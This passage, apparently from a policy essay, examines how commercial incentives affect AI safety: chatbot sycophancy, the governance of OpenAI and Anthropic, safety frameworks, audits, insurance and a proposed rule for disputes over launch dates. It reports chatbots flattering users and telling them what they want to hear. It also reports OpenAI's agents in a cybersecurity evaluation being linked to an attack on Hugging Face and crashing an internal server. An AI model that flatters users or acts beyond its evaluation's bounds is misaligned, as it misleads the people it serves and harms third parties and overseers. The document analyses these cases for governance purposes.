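Customers are most likely to correct a model's sycophancy when they use it for work whose mistakes soon become obvious. If a coding assistant praises faulty code and the program then crashes, the programmer's employer has a reason to switch to a more critical assistant. An AI developer that earns most of its money from such customers has a commercial reason to make its models blunt, which may also benefit people who ask the same models for personal advice.

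Commercial incentives can also correct obvious flattery. People complained about the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen, since a chatbot that calls every idea brilliant soon becomes irritating and useless. But that update was unusually flattering, and people liked the ordinary level of agreement that Cheng and colleagues measured. Competition may even keep flattery at the highest level that users don't notice.

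The supplement shop pays the developer, but the shop's customers bear the risk. An honest shop would want the model to warn a customer that a supplement may interact with her blood thinners, if only to avoid a lawsuit. A dishonest shop would prefer a model that left the warning out, and would buy from any developer who offered one. The developer can't leave this decision to the market, because competition for the dishonest shop's business rewards omitting the warning.

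A company could reduce some of these problems by asking for feedback later. It could ask the woman with the candle business after six months whether the advice had been good, instead of counting thumbs-up clicks straight after an answer. OpenAI said after its rollback that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Later feedback would help with business advice, because she will eventually see how it affected her finances, but it would help less with quarrels. A man who never apologised to his sister may remain satisfied with the chatbot that told him he needn't. To catch that, the company would need people other than the user to judge a sample of conversations, and a rule that lets them overrule the usage figures.

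A developer that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose some customers if people rate a flattering answer 9% higher. It also can't easily advertise that the chatbot will tell them they are wrong. The loss might be smaller than the ratings suggest, because a chatbot can disagree politely. Stanford reports that merely telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. A developer could look for a version that people like almost as much and that still mentions the other person's side of a dispute.

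Some product goals need less care. A travel company can train its assistant to complete as many bookings as possible if a completed booking means that the customer got the flight she asked for at the price she saw. It should re-examine that goal if cancellations the next morning rise along with bookings.

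## Whether company structure can keep safety decisions apart from commercial ones

An AI developer needs someone who can change its launch plans even while sales are rising. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to give someone that power through their legal structures. OpenAI's rules require directors to ignore profit when they decide certain matters. Anthropic's rules let directors weigh profit, but give people with no financial stake in the company the power to choose most of the directors.

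### OpenAI: when directors must ignore profit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the commitments made to California. The nonprofit keeps special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors.

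The most unusual commitment is that, when deciding "safety and security issues", the company's directors must consider only its mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A director may think about revenue when setting the price of a subscription, but not when deciding whether a model that could help hackers is safe to release. The rule covers only this one class of ethical decisions and, unlike the separation thesis, does not keep ethics out of business decisions.

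Profit can still influence these decisions through OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. A director might argue that an early launch would bring in money, that the money would keep OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival, and that humanity would be better off as a result. She has arguably kept to the rule, since she hasn't mentioned the shareholders. But she has to explain how the money would help, and a colleague can ask what four extra weeks of sales would pay for that OpenAI couldn't afford anyway.

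The nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases models. Under the memorandum, the company must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

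The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issue", but it applies the term to everything the committee does in its official role. A launch date therefore becomes a safety issue if the committee takes it up, but if nobody tells the committee about it, staff or managers have in effect decided that it isn't one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, reported in September that OpenAI hadn't published the contract or explained how it interprets the term.

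Much can depend on that early decision, as the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face show. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. The staff may have misjudged the danger, in which case a rule about ignoring profit wouldn't have helped them.

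There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. The Delaware attorney general stated that it could stop a new product (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In May 2026, Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Earlier, when the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

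His testimony answers part of Weissman's complaint, since a committee that delays a launch has some control over it. The testimony would be more reassuring if we knew how long the delays lasted and what they cost, because a company that readily accepts a two-day delay might react differently to a two-month one.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that at least two directors, including Kolter, serve only the nonprofit within a year. OpenAI hadn't named the second by September 2026, about a month before the deadline. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

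These directors have to ignore profit for one agenda item and consider it for the next. They receive annual training on their duties, and people can sometimes set aside a consideration when their role requires it, as a judge does with evidence she has ruled inadmissible. But a judge doesn't usually have a commercial tie to the defendant, as a director who runs one of OpenAI's largest customers does to OpenAI. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) notes that OpenAI didn't respond when reporters asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

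If the company defied the committee, the nonprofit could enforce the contract or remove the company's directors. California could also go to court. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the state's consent, but the state might give it. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price.

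### Anthropic: who chooses the directors

OpenAI's earlier structure had already shown that legal control can be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 its board, which had no duty to make money for shareholders, fired Sam Altman. Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable shares objected. Within five days Altman was back, and two of the three remaining directors who had fired him were leaving the board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes Anthropic's general counsel spending that weekend assuring investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic.

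Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns one share, which pays no dividends but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They also generally don't vote on other matters, so if they dislike how Anthropic launches models, they have to change the directors and wait for the new ones to act.

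Those directors can consider profit when they discuss safety. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the prospectus (the document that describes a company to potential shareholders) says they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its public benefit purpose. A hospital at risk of a break-in could count among those affected. The directors have to consider it, but they may decide that a launch is valuable enough to justify some risk to it.

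The trust shares control with Anthropic's seven founders, who hold one share through a separate company. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the founders also own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they would personally gain less from a hasty launch, though still a great deal.

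The trust can also be overridden. Fortune reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement. Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus that Anthropic filed in the autumn and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trustees. If he is right, the trust protects the company much better from impatient outside shareholders than from its own leaders. That may be enough while the founders are more cautious than the market, but the trust isn't an independent check on whether they are.

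The trust also took time to gain influence. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online discussion from 2024, quotes a plan for the trust to elect three of five directors by that November. Anthropic's executives had chosen the trust's first members. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, the announcement that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority came in April 2026.

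Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Someone who runs a drug company should know a lot about testing products before selling them. But neither member is an AI researcher, so they would probably rely on Anthropic's staff to know which tests a model still needed.

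### How a framework turns a launch into a threshold decision

Directors see only a few decisions, so companies use safety frameworks for the rest. Staff test a model to see which level of each dangerous capability it has reached. If it crosses a threshold, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing the model or, at the highest levels, before developing it further. At OpenAI, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

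A company can set its standards before a rival's launch puts pressure on them, and its managers can then choose any release date after the safeguards are ready.

The launch date can affect the result of a safety test. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can complete at least 50 of 100 practice break-ins. After three weeks, the testers have got the model to complete 46. With three more weeks to write better instructions and give it better tools, they would get it to complete 55. If the managers stop the tests early to meet the launch date, they can truthfully report that the model scored below the threshold. They have treated the date as a commercial matter and the model's capability as a safety matter, but the capability they measured depended on the date.

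A framework also covers only the dangers it lists. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, a harm that OpenAI's launch tests didn't measure. The committee's power to halt a model below the thresholds is valuable for both reasons, provided somebody tells the committee what the tests missed.

### How competition changed the frameworks

In the same month as that update, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might lower its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

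As with GPT-2, holding a model back does little once people can get the same help elsewhere. But the least careful company then influences everyone else's standards. On a ten-point scale of safeguards, a developer at 8 could drop to 4 when a rival launches at 3 and still be the more careful of the two. The condition about overall risk should prevent this if the drop would put more people in danger. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition, while it was losing customers to the rival.

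In February 2026 Anthropic made a larger change to its policy, which had committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

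This is the prisoner's dilemma from the payoff table, and it is a reasonable argument against a pledge that binds one company whatever the others do. It is also convenient, because a company in a close race can almost always say that it lacks a significant lead. Anthropic still delayed a training run in November 2026, after dropping the pledge. But a pledge is most useful to outsiders when keeping it would be expensive, and they can no longer rely on this one in those cases.

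Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now puts more emphasis on disclosure and on what the whole industry should do. The version that took effect in July has sections on risk reports, external review and recommendations for other developers, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. An outside reviewer who reads a risk report may notice a weak argument that Anthropic's own staff missed, but that does not guarantee that the company will wait before going ahead.

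Another problem with OpenAI's framework in 2026 was that it didn't specify safeguards for a model at the "critical" level, the most dangerous on the company's scale. OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain points out that it gave its model Astra that label for cybersecurity before making the update. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training and added protections in the meantime, and it promised to revise the framework. But it still had to work out what safeguards such a model required while a product was waiting.

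### What outsiders can block

California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state penalise them if they break it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with this law and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate its models, while under the new document it "may" seek their input. The new document also applies mainly to models the company has released, although the attack on Hugging Face came from a test.

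A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, though OpenAI may only have wanted to keep its legal duties clear. SB 53 also doesn't let an official veto a launch. The developer pays for its own compliance, and if it breaks its framework, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is small compared with the $20 million the hypothetical developer stood to earn from an early release.

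Illinois's audit law requires an outside auditor. This helps less if the auditor only compares the company's conduct with its own framework, because she then can't object to a hasty launch that the framework allows. The company would normally pay her, as companies pay the accountants who audit their books. Turning her away would break the law, not just a promise. But an auditor who reports once a year is unlikely to stop a launch planned for next week, so her main influence would be on how carefully staff keep records and follow procedures.

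Evaluators who work inside the company could notice a skipped test much sooner. Amodei promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised to match him. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will do this much alone but thinks the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing down has to cover the whole industry. The evaluators were promised access but no veto, so the company would still decide when to launch. If it ignored them, they could resign or, if their contracts let them, tell the public.

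Those contracts can therefore affect how candid evaluators are. An evaluator whom the company pays and can dismiss at a week's notice has a reason to understate a serious problem. She would be more independent if several developers paid into a common fund and someone outside those companies assigned evaluators to them. She would also need permission to publish her findings, because managers have nothing to fear from ignoring a warning that only they can read.

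The White House accord of September 29 is broader but has less force. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. Each company would presumably pay for its own auditor, and a company that refused to cooperate would risk embarrassment and the president's anger. The accord might still help a safety team whose managers don't want to be the first to break a public promise.

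People harmed by a model can sue, but usually only after the launch, and only if they can tell which model was involved. If they win, the company has to pay, and a court can enforce the judgment.

An insurer can price the risk of a new model before launch. Suppose it offers to cover the model for $2 million if the developer completes six weeks of tests, or for $12 million if the developer stops after three. Skipping the last three weeks then adds $10 million to the premium, and no victim, such as a hospital, has to prove anything first. But if the policy pays out no more than $500 million, the premium won't reflect most of the damage from a $15 billion disaster. The insurer can refuse to cover the launch, but it can't block the launch unless a law or a large customer requires the developer to have insurance.

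Anthropic has told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause and that it may not be able to insure itself adequately, according to CBS News. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, enough to pay most claims itself. Victims of a disaster too large for either the insurer or the company to pay for have the most reason to worry about the gap in coverage.

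### What Anthropic's prospectus told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is the best public statement by a leading AI developer of how its mission might cost its shareholders money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning that the company's structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The company also told investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, which could reduce the value of their shares.

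These warnings weaken Friedman's objection to managers who spend shareholders' money on social aims. Anyone who bought shares in November 2026 could have read that the company might put its mission first, so if Anthropic then delays a launch to protect hospitals, it isn't imposing an unexpected tax on them. The argument works less well for people who never chose the shares. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that funds that automatically copy a stock index would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, and most people who save through such funds won't have read the prospectus.

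Investors didn't seem frightened. Anthropic sold the shares for $83 each, and they began trading at $111.50. Perhaps buyers approved of the mission or thought that caution would be profitable in the long run. They may also have doubted that the company would ever give up much money. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic encouraged this doubt by playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, one of the activities that most worry safety researchers.

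Anthropic's bills may put more pressure on its launch dates than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At the third quarter's rate, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a few delays, but its special shares protect the directors only from votes, not from suppliers' demands for payment.

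OpenAI was still private in November and was reportedly aiming to go public in 2027. Not For Private Gain calls on it to confirm before then that the nonprofit's special shares and the committee's contract will still be in place afterward. Investors should want to know this too, since the committee could halt a product they had funded.

### When two teams disagree about a launch date

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on June 20, after ten days of outside testing. A rival announces a similar model, and the product team asks to launch on June 10. It calls this a scheduling decision because the company's own tests have finished, the model is below every threshold in the framework, and the outside tests were an extra. The safety team calls it a safety decision because the outside testers might find something the staff missed.

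Under OpenAI's rules, if the launch date is a safety issue, the directors can't consider the sales from ten extra days, and the committee can halt the launch even though the model is below the thresholds. If the date is a scheduling issue, the directors can consider those sales, and the committee may never hear about it. This gives the product team a strong reason to call it a scheduling issue, and the stricter the rule about safety issues, the stronger that reason becomes. Kolter could settle the matter by taking it up, but the information he receives might not mention a ten-day change.

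Under Anthropic's rules, the directors weigh the same interests whether or not they call the launch date a safety matter, so the product team gains little by avoiding the word. But those interests always include sales, and the trustees can't veto the launch. The trustees could replace directors who kept approving hasty launches, but by then this model would have been on sale for months. The safety team would do better to go to the board's safety and risk committee, if it can get a hearing within a few days.

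Either company could address this with a rule for disputes over launch dates. If the safety team objected to a date in writing, the date would count as a safety matter until a reviewer who doesn't report to the product team decided otherwise. The model would stay unreleased while the product team tried to persuade the reviewer to allow the earlier date. Without such a rule, the safety team has to find someone to stop a launch that is already going ahead.

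The rule would cost the company money, because safety teams can be wrong and may sometimes object just to get more time. Suppose the company has 40 launches a year, the safety team objects to ten, and each review delays a launch by two days at a cost of $1 million a day. The reviews then cost $20 million a year. Even if eight of the objections are unfounded, the rule is worthwhile as long as the other two prevent more than $20 million of harm in total. If the team objected to all 40 launches, the cost would rise to $80 million, and the company would have good reason to ask whether it was using the rule properly.

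The reviewer can decide whether the date is a safety matter or a commercial one without knowing how dangerous the model is. She can let the product team choose the date if the outside testers were only going to repeat the company's automated tests. If they were going to try attacks that nobody at the company had tried, the date is a safety matter, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

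The reviewer should also write down her reasons. An embedded evaluator could read them a year later, look up the faults users had found since, and see how often she had sent a date back to the product team when the missing tests would have caught one of those faults.
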